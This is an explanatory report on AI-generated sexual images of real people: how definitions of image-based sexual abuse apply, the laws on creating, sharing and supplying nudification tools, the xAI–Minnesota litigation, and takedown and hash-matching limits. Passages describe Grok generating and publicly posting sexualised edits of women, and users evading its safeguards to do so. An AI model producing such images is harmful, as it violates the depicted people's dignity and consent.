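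The 2017 wording covers only photographs and films, so it needs a small change here. Benn is less definite about a picture that looks like someone but was made without any photograph of that person. She leaves the case open in a note, but says in her conclusion that her argument can explain why such a picture is objectionable if the maker intended people to recognise the person.

Given most women's names, though, a model will invent a person. If the user then posts the invented nude with a real woman's name and workplace, her colleagues may see at once that it isn't her, but a stranger who searches for her name will not. Only the caption identifies her, so calling her the depicted person is a stretch. The post could still harass and humiliate her, and UNFPA's wider definition of image-based abuse easily covers it.

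It is less clear whether the definition covers drawings, because people have made rude pictures of each other for centuries. Kirkpatrick tries to protect artists by distinguishing depiction from simulation. An artist who paints a celebrity from a photograph, or draws a crude caricature of a politician, interprets the person through his own skill, whereas a deepfake system processes data from a person's face to generate a performance that the person never gave. De Ruiter reaches a similar result by applying the right she proposes only to "hyper-realistic" footage.

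Image generators make this line hard to draw because they can turn a woman's photograph into a sexual cartoon. De Ruiter's right wouldn't cover the cartoon because it isn't realistic. Kirkpatrick's account seems to cover it, since software processed her face to make it. Benn would also require consent, because she thinks a photograph stays connected to the person even after a filter makes it look hand-drawn. Kirkpatrick's emphasis on algorithms also risks excluding too much. Pasting a head onto a nude by hand involves no learning system, yet McGlynn and Rackley rightly put that case in the category in 2017. Kirkpatrick says that people's authority over their image extends to abuse without AI, so he can condemn the pasted head, but he then needs something other than the algorithm to distinguish it from the oil painting.

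Realism is better understood as adding to the harm. Unlike a cartoon, a realistic fake can serve as false evidence that a woman did something. But a cartoon can still sexualise her against her will, which is the wrong the 2017 definition was written to capture. Extending the category to every drawing, however, would include private sketches, satire and a good deal of art. The photograph-or-film wording gives a rough reason not to go that far. An obvious drawing sent to the woman or posted under her name is harassment whether or not it is image-based sexual abuse.

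Lookalikes raise the question of whether the maker intended the resemblance. Benn imagines identical twins, one of whom appears in pornography. The other could reasonably object that people will think it is her, while the first could reply that the pictures are of herself. The pictures look like the objecting twin but have no material connection to her. If the maker of a synthetic picture had never heard of the woman it resembles, she is in a similar position, and he has not abused her. But if he deliberately made a near-copy of her, with slightly different hair so that he could deny it, he has depicted her.

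Asking whether a man meant to depict a particular woman doesn't bring back the motive requirement that McGlynn and Rackley removed, because it is a separate question from whether he did it for revenge, money or a joke. His intent is still hard to prove, particularly when the likeness would convince her friends but not a court. Benn notes that sometimes only people who know someone well can recognise her, and for a private individual those are often the people whose opinion matters most.

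Images of invented people are the simplest case, because the person shown doesn't exist and so can't consent or refuse. De Ruiter limits her argument to deepfakes of real people and sets aside "avatar" deepfakes, which show people who don't exist. Feminist objections to pornography as such, for example that it teaches men to see women as objects, apply equally to images of invented women. But these objections concern the effect on women in general, so they don't make the image abuse of a depicted person. Someone who repeatedly sends such images to a colleague is using them to harass, but the victim is the colleague who receives them.

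### Performers and people in the training data

Rini and Cohen describe a face-swapped pornographic video as showing a composite of one woman's face and another's body. They say the composite's apparent wishes are not those of either woman. Alia James, a retired performer they quote from an interview, said that deepfakes show "a complete lack of respect for the porn performers in the movie".

Two parts of McGlynn and Rackley's definition conflict when a fake uses a film performer's body. They hold that "consent to one course of action is not consent to another", so a performer who agreed to appear in one film has not agreed to let a stranger use her body in a fake. But they don't count a magazine model's published nude as private. The performer also chose to publish, so the definition excludes her under the original meaning of "private".

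The performer has a better claim under the later meaning, control over sexual portrayal, and two arguments support it. Benn says that a photograph of somebody from the neck down is still a photograph of her, even if she is unrecognisable, so a performer can be depicted without her face. Kirkpatrick discusses a different wrong to a performer, in which somebody copies one of an actor's real scenes with a body double and adds the actor's face. The fake shows nothing that the actor hasn't done on film, but Kirkpatrick compares it to forging a cheque for money that the signatory owes, which is still forgery.

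The performer whose body is used in a face swap isn't in quite the same position as the woman whose face is added, because the swap usually removes the performer's face and doesn't attribute new acts to her. She may not suffer the same shame or fear, and her complaint may be closer to that of a worker whose work has been taken. It becomes more personal if viewers recognise her from a tattoo or from the original film. The category can include her only if it gives up the ideas that a victim must be recognisable and that a published image can't be private.

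Images made by nudification or from text prompts usually have no single performer. The software makes up the body from patterns it learned from very many pictures, which raises the question of whether the resulting image depicts everyone in them. Benn thinks editing can eventually break the link between a person and an image, as when a single pixel from someone's photograph sets the skin colour in a sexual picture, but she doesn't say exactly where the link breaks. In a note on image generators, she adds that if it never broke, anyone whose photographs trained a model could potentially object to any pornography made with it.

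If every sexual output depicted everyone in the training data, a nude of one named student would also wrong an enormous number of strangers in the same way, and the category would no longer distinguish the student from them. That is a good reason to think that an output does not depict people merely because their photographs were in the training data. People may have strong grounds for objecting to a company that took their photographs without asking, but their objection is to the taking and use of their data, and it applies whether the model makes nudes or landscapes.

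There are two exceptions. If a model reproduces a recognisable person from its training data, the output depicts her, even if the user never typed her name. And if developers share a dataset that contains somebody's leaked nude, each transfer distributes her image again. McGlynn and Rackley count forwarding even if the recipient has already seen the image, so this abuse falls within the definition before anyone trains a model.

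### Is the maker of the tool a perpetrator?

McGlynn and Rackley write that the websites and social media companies that host images "play a key role in perpetrating and facilitating" the abuse, because the harm would be much smaller without them.

If hosting an image counts as distributing it, a nudification service ought to count as creating the images it generates, since it makes them itself, while a host only stores images that somebody else made. A profit motive doesn't exclude the service, because the definition has no motive requirement.

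The reason McGlynn and Rackley give is too broad to apply without a limit, however. The harm would also be smaller without phones, cameras or internet connections, and nobody thinks that a camera manufacturer takes part in every secret filming. What separates the host from the manufacturer is that the host's own service handles the particular picture. Applied to image generation, this gives different answers for different companies:

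- A nudification site handles the photograph and produces the nude, so it is a creator alongside its user.
- Grok's operator is a creator too, and also a distributor when Grok posts the result in public.
- The developer of an open-weight model never receives the photograph or the picture, so it creates the means and not the image.
- Someone who trains and shares a modified model of one named woman also makes no image by doing so, but has already singled her out.

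The modified model is the hardest of these cases for the definition. A maker who offers one for producing sexual pictures has chosen the victim and done much of the work of making them, but the definition doesn't cover him because no image exists until somebody uses the model. A ban on preparing or supplying the means of abuse would fit his conduct better than a broader meaning of "creation".

Including a company in the category doesn't establish how much blame it deserves. McGlynn and Rackley don't assume that every act of distribution should be a crime, and we can't assume that every act of creation should be one either. A company that advertises software for undressing women has made abuse its business, while the operator of a general image editor may have tried to prevent abuse and failed. De Ruiter concludes that deepfake technology is "morally suspect" but not wrong in itself, since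 it can also restore the voices of people who lost them through illness. She leaves the ethics of producing and spreading the technology to future research.

UNFPA's definition of technology-facilitated gender-based violence fits companies less well because it covers only acts committed by individuals. Under this definition, millions of requests to one service can count as millions of separate acts, while the company that fulfilled them all can be left out.

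### Which cases does the category cover?

The category covers synthetic nudes of real people, whether posted or never shared, and pictures generated from a person's name, if "image" includes generated pictures and "private" refers to control over sexual portrayal. It covers drawings and synthetic sexual images of politicians, lookalikes and performers only if someone reads part of the definition broadly or adds facts that the picture doesn't show. It doesn't cover invented people or people whose photos were used as training data, because it requires a depicted person.

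| Case | Real person shown? | Sexual? | Private? | Does the category cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude of a fellow student, posted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same nude, unshared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the definition requires sharing |
| Politician in a bikini | Yes | Depends on context | Yes, if sexual | Only when stretched |
| Picture from a name alone | Yes, if recognisable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
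| Obvious drawing | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Only when stretched |
| Lookalike | Only if the maker meant her | Yes | Yes, if it depicts her | Only when stretched |
| Invented person | No | Yes | Nobody's privacy is at stake | No |
| Performer's body in a face swap | Yes, though often unrecognisable | Yes | Not in the original sense | Only when stretched |
| People in the training data | No, unless the model reproduces them | Depends on the output | Not in the output | No |

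## What do laws built on this category say about synthetic images?

Most of the newer laws treat a published, realistic sexual fake much like a leaked photograph. They differ in how they treat people who make a fake and keep it, people who threaten to publish one, and companies that supply the software. They also usually require that the image look real, a condition missing from McGlynn and Rackley's 2017 definition, which is based on whether an image exploits someone's sexual identity.

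### The US federal offence

The main federal law in the United States is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It made publishing intimate images without consent a crime from May 2025, and it separately requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act's term for a fake is "digital forgery", meaning an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person that was made or altered with software, AI or any other technological means, and that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic one.

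For a fake of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that someone knowingly published it through an online service, and that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm.

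Congress wrote a separate offence for real images, which differs mainly in its first condition. The publisher must have known, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. For fakes, the condition is instead a lack of consent, which avoids the question of how a picture can be private if it reveals nothing the person had kept hidden.

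The harm condition is wider than England's old requirement of intent to distress, because a man who posts a fake as a joke is guilty if the woman suffers. But if she never finds out and nobody who knows her sees it, prosecutors may struggle to prove either intent or harm.

The performer whose body appears in a face swap is unlikely to meet the second condition. She could count as identifiable, since the Act accepts a birthmark or another recognisable feature, but unlike the woman whose face was added to the film, she exposed her body voluntarily in a commercial setting.

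Publishing a fake of an adult carries up to two years in prison, the same maximum as publishing a real image. The maximums differ only for threats, at 18 months for fakes and two years for real images. Congress therefore gave little weight to Sir Oliver Heald's 2016 argument that fakes do less damage.

A threat is an offence only if it is a threat to publish a picture and is meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The wording does not require the picture to exist yet, so the offence appears to cover someone who threatens to post a deepfake they have not made.

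Making a fake is not an offence under the Act. A student who nudifies a photograph of a fellow student and keeps it does not break this law, and neither does one who shows it to friends on his phone, because publication has to happen through an online service. The Act does not define "publish", so courts will have to decide whether sending the picture to one friend in a private message counts as publishing it.

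Supplying a nudification tool is not an offence under the Act either. It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that also posts the resulting image, as xAI did through Grok's public account. "Any person" can include a company, but prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly published a forgery, which is difficult when software posts the picture automatically.

The Act gives victims no express right to sue. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, explains that a 2022 law already lets people sue over real images, but that it is unsettled whether that law covers fakes. In 2025 Congress created separate offences for real and fake images and did not amend the 2022 law, so a court could infer that the 2022 law covers only real images. But Congress also defined a digital forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses, which could support the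 opposite reading.

### Is a bikini edit an intimate image?

An image edited to show someone in a bikini usually isn't an intimate image under US federal law. The 2025 Act uses the definition from the 2022 law, codified as *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. An image qualifies if it shows a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a woman's uncovered nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct.

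An image edited to show a politician in a bikini and added under her own post therefore falls outside the criminal offence, however degrading it is, unless the edit adds one of those things. The most common request in Fontana and colleagues' Grok sample was for more revealing clothing, so the Act probably misses a large share of what those users asked for. McGlynn and Rackley rejected the phrase "sexually explicit" to avoid the kind of gap that the federal definition has.

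Such a narrow test makes a criminal law more certain. Juries can agree fairly easily on whether a nipple is visible, but they may disagree about whether a bikini picture is sexual, mocking or both. However, the test Congress chose excludes many of the pictures that brought the problem to public attention in January 2026.

### The first seizure of websites

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized two domains that hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the 2025 Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Act lets courts order the forfeiture of property used to commit the offence, in this case the domains.

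Italian cyber police had found the operation and passed evidence to France. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June and accused him of being an administrator. French investigators reportedly counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, as well as 200,000 user accounts. The women included heads of state, legislators, journalists and athletes.

The seizure suggests that prosecutors apply the "indistinguishable" test in the definition of a digital forgery to the picture itself, not to what a website says about it. One site's landing page described its pictures as digitally retouched, so an attentive visitor would have known that they were fake, but prosecutors still treated them as forgeries. Prosecutors also did not accept that a sexual fake of a politician is a matter of public concern just because she holds office.

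A warrant requires only probable cause, though, so a trial court could read the test differently. A defendant might argue that a visible label is part of the image "as a whole". If courts agreed, anyone could avoid the offence by adding a label, even though people in Kugler and Pace's experiment considered labelled deepfakes highly harmful too.

Investigators also interviewed one victim, who said the images had caused her psychological harm. Her statement matters because of the harm condition, which would be hard to prove separately for 14,000 people. Seizing a domain doesn't require proof for each person on the site, but it doesn't delete anyone's copies of the pictures.

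### England and Wales

Making a fake sexual image of an adult without their consent is a crime in England and Wales, even if nobody else ever sees it. Parliament reached that position in two steps.

The first step was the Online Safety Act 2023, which replaced the 2015 offence with new offences in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 from 31 January 2024. It is now a crime to share an intimate photograph or film without consent, whatever the motive. The maximum sentence is higher for threatening to share one, or for sharing one to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification. The law covers computer-made images that appear to be photographs or films, including the merged and altered pictures that the 2015 law left out. In a case about a threat, prosecutors do not have to prove that the picture exists.

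The second step was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create or request a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent. Both offences came into force on 6 February 2026, about a month after the Grok episode peaked. Someone who prompts a chatbot for such an image is most naturally its creator, while the request offence fits someone who commissions one from a freelancer or asks for one on a forum.

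Together these offences come closer to the 2017 definition than US federal law does, because they cover both creation and distribution, and the basic offences don't depend on motive. They also set a lower threshold for an intimate image, which includes one showing breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear. A picture edited to show a woman in her bra counts, but a bikini edit is less certain because swimwear is not necessarily underwear.

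None of these offences targets the company that supplies the tool. The government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and ministers said in January 2026 that they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make supplying them a crime. The proposal covered tools designed to make such images, which fits a nudification site much better than a general chatbot.

### The European Union

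The EU's law on this, Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence, sets minimum rules that member states have to write into their own law by 14 June 2027. Until a country has done so, its prosecutors have to rely on existing national offences.

Article 5 of the directive covers three acts. The first is making real intimate images accessible to the public without consent. The second is producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public. The third is threatening to do either of these to coerce someone. The first two are covered only if the conduct is likely to cause serious harm.

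Because of the word "then", Article 5 makes producing a deepfake an offence only if publication follows, so it does not cover a picture that is never shared. The European Institute for Gender Equality's definition also requires publication, while some groups count creation alone as abuse.

The second part of Article 5 has a less obvious gap. Nudification often produces a picture of a woman just standing naked, which is not clearly a "sexually explicit activity". The first part mentions intimate parts, but it does not clearly cover a body that software made up. National legislators can close the gap by going beyond the minimum, and they can also criminalise creation.

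The directive makes cyberstalking, defined as repeatedly or continuously placing someone under surveillance, a separate offence in Article 6. Cyberflashing, or sending an unsolicited picture of genitals, falls under cyber harassment in Article 7. Both choices resemble UNFPA's list, which names stalking alongside image-based abuse. Classing cyberflashing as harassment also settles, for EU law, the dispute over whether it belongs with leaks and deepfakes.

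The EU regulates the tools through the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI outright. The original bans did not include nudification. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add it, with compliance required by 2 December 2026. The agreed ban covers systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and also systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. The second part matters more for general image generators, since almost none of them is made for nudification.

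### What US state laws cover

Ding and colleagues read the federal Act and 63 state laws from 44 states, and coded each by the technologies it regulates. They used a list kept by the campaign group Public Citizen, last consulted on 7 May 2026. Most of the laws punish individuals who create, solicit or share the images, and only five explicitly apply to technology companies or the people behind a tool.

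Two of those five, in California and New York, concern platforms and websites where images appear. The other three concern creation. Tennessee makes it an offence to possess, distribute or produce technology designed to make the prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology that someone used to make a deepfake, if the company had no reasonable safeguards. Texas makes it a crime for an individual to create an intimate deepfake without consent, with an exemption for providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software.

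Ding and colleagues point out that a tool clearly designed for nudification that nobody has used would be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. The reverse case, a general image editor with weak safeguards, is more common. The Tennessee law would probably not cover such an editor because it is not designed for nudification, while the Arkansas law was written with such products in mind.

The count of five is probably slightly low. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that California has also passed a law on operators of nudification services, while the only California law among the five is about social media. A law against "creating" an image might also apply to a company whose system generates it, depending on how a court reads the word. Ding and colleagues complain that several states criminalise creation without specifying who counts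 as the creator.

They conclude that laws against individuals alone cannot prevent abuse at this scale. That is plausible because one service can fulfil millions of requests, but counting laws doesn't show how well they work. A state where police enforce a single offence may protect people better than a state with three unenforced ones.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification services

In May 2026, Minnesota went further than the other states by making services liable for how people use them. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. It also forbids advertising such a service.

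The law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show, where the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part is that person's. The reference to an original image fits an edited photograph better than a picture generated from a name alone.

Minnesota's definition of an intimate part, which comes from its criminal code, includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) distinguishes a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo from a fully clothed person whom software puts in one. On the state's reading, the law covers the second case, as well as many of the bikini edits that the federal Act misses.

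The ban has no exception for consent and applies regardless of what the company knew. It exempts a service only if the user needs substantial technological or artistic skill to nudify an image with it, which protects ordinary photo-editing software. It is less clear whether the exemption protects open-weight models. Installing one takes some skill, but the exemption concerns the skill needed to alter the image, and typing a request takes very little. Ding and colleagues read the law as covering apps and websites but not the underlying models.

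People whose images a service has nudified can sue for up to three times their actual damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. TechSpot reports that xAI calculated that 100,000 such images could cost a business $50 billion, which is correct if each image brings one maximum penalty.

At a legislative hearing in February, three women described how one man they knew and trusted had nudified pictures of them and dozens of others. One had missed two months of work and gone into debt. Another said she would have to tell employers about the pictures because she did not know where they were. Her testimony shows why the line between making and sharing matters less to victims than it does in law, since they have to live with the possibility that the pictures are circulating even if no one has shared them.

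| Law | Making without sharing | Sharing | Threatening | Supplying the tool | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Yes, if published online | Yes | No | Offences in force since May 2025 |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, England and Wales | Yes, and requesting | Yes | Yes | No | Sharing and threats since January 2024, making since February 2026 |
| EU Directive 2024/1385, Article 5 | No | Yes, if public and likely to cause serious harm | Yes, if meant to coerce | No | National laws due by June 2027 |
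| Minnesota's nudification law | The service is liable, not the user | No | No | Yes | On hold since October 2026 |

### The free-speech challenge

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the company objected that the law has no safe harbour for businesses that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covers pictures the person agreed to or even made of herself. It also called the definition of an intimate part too broad, since people routinely show some of those body parts in public.

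Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudification apps or for Musk but thinks xAI is right. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) compares the ban with Minnesota's older law against sharing private sexual images. In 2020 the state's supreme court reviewed the older law under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The court upheld the older law because it defined the images precisely, required intent and lack of consent, covered only private speech and had seven exemptions. The new law requires neither intent nor lack of consent.

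The state first replies that the ban regulates a tool, not speech. Its lawyers say that xAI describes Grok's image generator as a product, and that the pictures are the expression of xAI's users. They also argue that xAI can't rely on its users' rights, because it claims to forbid them from nudifying people and has sued some of them for doing it.

The tool argument is strong against a website that only undresses people in images. It is weaker against a general image editor, because deciding whether the company broke the law requires looking at what the picture shows. That makes the ban look like a restriction on content, which courts normally review under strict scrutiny.

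The state argues that even if the court treats the ban as a restriction on speech, the ban is narrow enough. It says the realism test excludes parody, and artists can still use software that depends on their own skill. It also argues that laws against sharing come too late, since "dignitary harm occurs at the moment of nudification". This is close to McGlynn's view that creating a sexual deepfake is itself a violation, but the state uses it as a legal argument for regulating the generator.

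The parody point works for a crude joke but not for a realistic one, since a satirical picture of a minister in swimwear could easily look real. The state's answer on consent, that a woman who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, is also weak because it amounts to conceding that the law bans some pictures that wrong nobody. The legislature could have added a consent exception, but services would then have to verify consent, and none of the 20 nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues studied tried to do that.

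Some of the state's best evidence also concerns a different problem, sexual images of children. The state cites xAI's figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. These figures show that misuse is common, but as Masnick notes, sexual images of children were already illegal and the ban is not limited to them.

Some organizations have taken unexpected sides in the dispute. The ACLU of Minnesota supported the bill in *HF 1606* (2026), although the ACLU is best known for defending free speech. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department, which enforces the federal law against deepfakes, had filed in support of xAI.

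### Where the Minnesota case stands

A federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold on 2 October 2026, after the district judge, Donovan Frank, had refused three times to do so. He denied emergency relief on 31 July and refused again on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives his reasons for the second refusal. Frank found that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state. MPR News (2026) reported that the constitutional issues were "complex" and that he left them for later in the case. He refused a third time when xAI asked him to suspend the law during its appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

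The Eighth Circuit, the region's appeals court, then granted xAI's request (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts consider the likely outcome of a case when they decide such requests, so the order is a bad sign for the state. But it doesn't show which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges, or whether a law with a consent exception or a safe harbour would survive.

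Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who writes on online speech, thinks the appeal could settle what an AI company has to know before a state can hold it liable. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), he describes the ban as a strict-liability law, meaning that the company's knowledge is irrelevant. The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in 1959, when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished them for stocking obscene books without knowing what was in them. The comparison helps xAI, but unlike a bookseller, who sells what others wrote, Grok generates the picture itself.

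Even so, the ban seems to have had an effect. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota by early September. The state also points out that xAI admits it can selectively switch off the relevant editing feature.

### Action against X and xAI

Governments outside Minnesota have mostly used platform, data protection and consumer protection laws against X and xAI, rather than the image offences. Those offences were written to apply to individuals, and several of the newer ones were not yet in force in January 2026.

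Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Data protection regulators in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February. Data protection laws are useful for bikini edits because they apply to the use of somebody's photograph as personal data, whether or not the resulting picture counts as intimate.

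Some other governments acted faster or more forcefully. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and California's attorney general told xAI on 16 January to stop producing and distributing the images. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February in a criminal investigation that included sexual deepfakes. Oregon and Virginia filed their lawsuits in November, long after X had restricted the feature. Opening an investigation or filing a suit does not establish that anyone broke the law, so these actions show how many legal routes are available but not how many will succeed.

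A British member of parliament who had criticised Musk sued xAI over fake images that Grok users made of her, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, and several American families have sued over images of their children. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

xAI, for its part, has begun suing users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, MPR News reports. These suits treat the user as the wrongdoer and the company as another injured party, which is how most image-abuse laws already divide responsibility.

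## Does notice and removal work for synthetic images?

Under notice and removal, a person reports an image and the platform has to take it down within a set time. This can get a published fake removed from a large platform that obeys the law, but it does little about new versions of the image or websites that ignore requests. US platforms have had this legal duty only since May 2026, so most of the evidence on how well it works predates it.

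### Why removal became the remedy

If the abuse consists of distributing an image, taking it down ends the abuse, or at least that part of it. Many of the victims McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed described harm that continued as long as the pictures might still be online. Facebook's *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019) reports that victims wanted fast but personal responses, because the damage grows the longer a picture stays up.

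McGlynn and Woods (2022), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse, Pornography Platforms and the Digital Services Act*, write that prosecution gives victims little help in getting pictures off the internet. They supported an amendment to the EU's then-proposed Digital Services Act that would have required pornography sites to collect uploaders' email addresses and phone numbers, employ trained moderators and remove reported images without undue delay.

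Removal suits leaks better than fakes. Leaks can also involve many images. Women who contacted the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline reported 42 on average, and men fewer than two. But a leak is limited to pictures that already exist, while anyone with an ordinary photograph of a woman can replace a deleted fake within minutes. And if making a fake is abusive in itself, removal does nothing about the fakes that are never published.

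### The procedure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Besides creating criminal offences, the Act requires every "covered platform" to run a removal process. PolicyRisk's *Notice and Removal of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions* reproduces the section. A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for user content or, as part of its regular business, publishes, curates, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images. Congress left out broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly show content they choose themselves, such as a news site with a comment section.

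The depicted person, or someone she authorises, starts the process with a written request. It has to contain:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant information about that;
- her contact details, or her representative's.

She doesn't need a court order or a police report. According to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, she doesn't need an account on the platform either.

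A woman who asks for removal doesn't have to show whether the picture is real. She only has to say that it shows her and that she didn't agree to its publication. This is a practical benefit of putting leaks and fakes in one category, because a woman who tells her employer that a nude is fake may have to prove that something never happened.

After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC tells platforms that people don't have to report each duplicate, and that every request should get a tracking number and an answer, including a reason if the picture stays up.

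Two days is still a long time for an image to stay up in a busy thread. When Grok posted its edits as replies under a woman's own photograph, many of her followers could have seen them well before a two-day removal deadline.

It is somewhat unclear whether the removal duty covers fakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so it raises the same question as the 2022 law that lets people sue over real images. The better reading seems to be that the section includes fakes, because the Act uses the word "authentic" where it means only real images. The FTC tells platforms that fakes are included, but a court could disagree.

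Even on the FTC's reading, the removal duty uses the same narrow definition of "intimate" as the criminal offence, so a platform can refuse to remove most bikini edits without breaking this law.

### What the FTC has done so far

The FTC tells victims that only platforms can remove the images, and that its job is to make sure they comply. In the week before the deadline of 19 May 2026, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X. On 19 May, the agency began enforcement and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026).

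A day later the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. FTC staff objected that the companies had no process for requesting removal, and the letters gave no sign that they had mishandled a request. Staff had "reason to believe" that each company was a covered platform in breach of the Act, but made no formal finding. The companies had 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply, and the press release warned of civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

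The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal rules by early December 2026. In September it was still asking for complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October the FTC (2026) persuaded a federal court to temporarily halt the operations of Digital Forensics, which it accuses of misleading victims of sexual blackmail into believing that it could identify the criminals and stop the attacks. That company sold help to victims, so the case is not evidence of how platforms handle removal requests. The Justice Department seized two deepfake domains in June under the criminal part of the Act.

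Seven months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of one doesn't show that platforms are complying or that the FTC is idle. Platforms may also have a defence under Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service notes that some companies have used it against the FTC, with mixed success. The Act has no provision on how the two laws interact. The removal section gives the depicted person no right to sue the platform herself, so she depends on the FTC taking up her complaint.

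### Does the duty reach a service that only generates images?

The warning letters are based on the assumption that a nudification service can be a covered platform. That is plausible for a site with a public gallery of its results, but much less clear for one that shows each picture only to the customer.

Such a site isn't a forum, so it would have to meet the second condition, which covers businesses that publish, host or "make available" these images. Giving a customer the finished nude arguably makes it available to him. But the removal duty applies to a picture "published on the covered platform", and handing a file to one person isn't publishing in the ordinary sense. On that reading, a generator could be a covered platform and have to put up a removal form, yet hold nothing it must remove. The letters refer to images "appearing on" the services. No court seems to have ruled on the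 point.

The procedure would be awkward even if a court agreed with the FTC. The depicted person would have to identify a picture she has probably never seen, on a site she may not know about. If she did, the site might delete its stored copy, which would help somewhat, but the customer would still have his own copy.

For images made by a chatbot such as Grok, notice and removal depends on publication. X is a forum, so it must respond to a valid request when Grok posts a nude there. A user who generates the same nude in a private session has not yet published anything.

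The Act covers open-weight models even less. A model that somebody runs at home is not a website or an online service. If someone trains a model to generate pictures of a named woman and shares it on a public site, the model file is not itself a picture, so she could ask the site to remove any nude samples posted with it, but not the model file.

### Why a fingerprint doesn't catch a new version

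Platforms use hash matching to look for copies of a removed picture. Software turns the picture into a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads, so the platform doesn't have to keep the picture. One kind of hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual hashes record the broad pattern of the image, so they still match after somebody has resized or compressed it.

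StopNCII, which the Revenge Porn Helpline runs for adults, lets companies share these hashes. A person selects a picture on her own phone or computer, the software calculates the hash there, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies then check uploads against it. The FTC advises platforms to send StopNCII the hashes of images they have removed, so that other platforms can block those images too.

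A simplified perceptual hash might shrink each picture to a four-by-four grid, then write 1 for every square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for the rest. If the average brightness is 51 out of 100 and the top row measures 80, 82, 78 and 20, that row becomes 1110. The software might then treat two pictures as copies if their grids of 1s and 0s differ in no more than two squares.

| Picture | Fingerprint | Squares that differ | Match? |
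|---|---|---|---|
| The fake she reported | 1110 1000 1001 0011 | | |
| The same fake with a white caption in one corner | 1110 1000 1001 1011 | 1 | Yes |
| A new fake of her in another pose and room | 0111 1010 0101 1000 | 8 | No |

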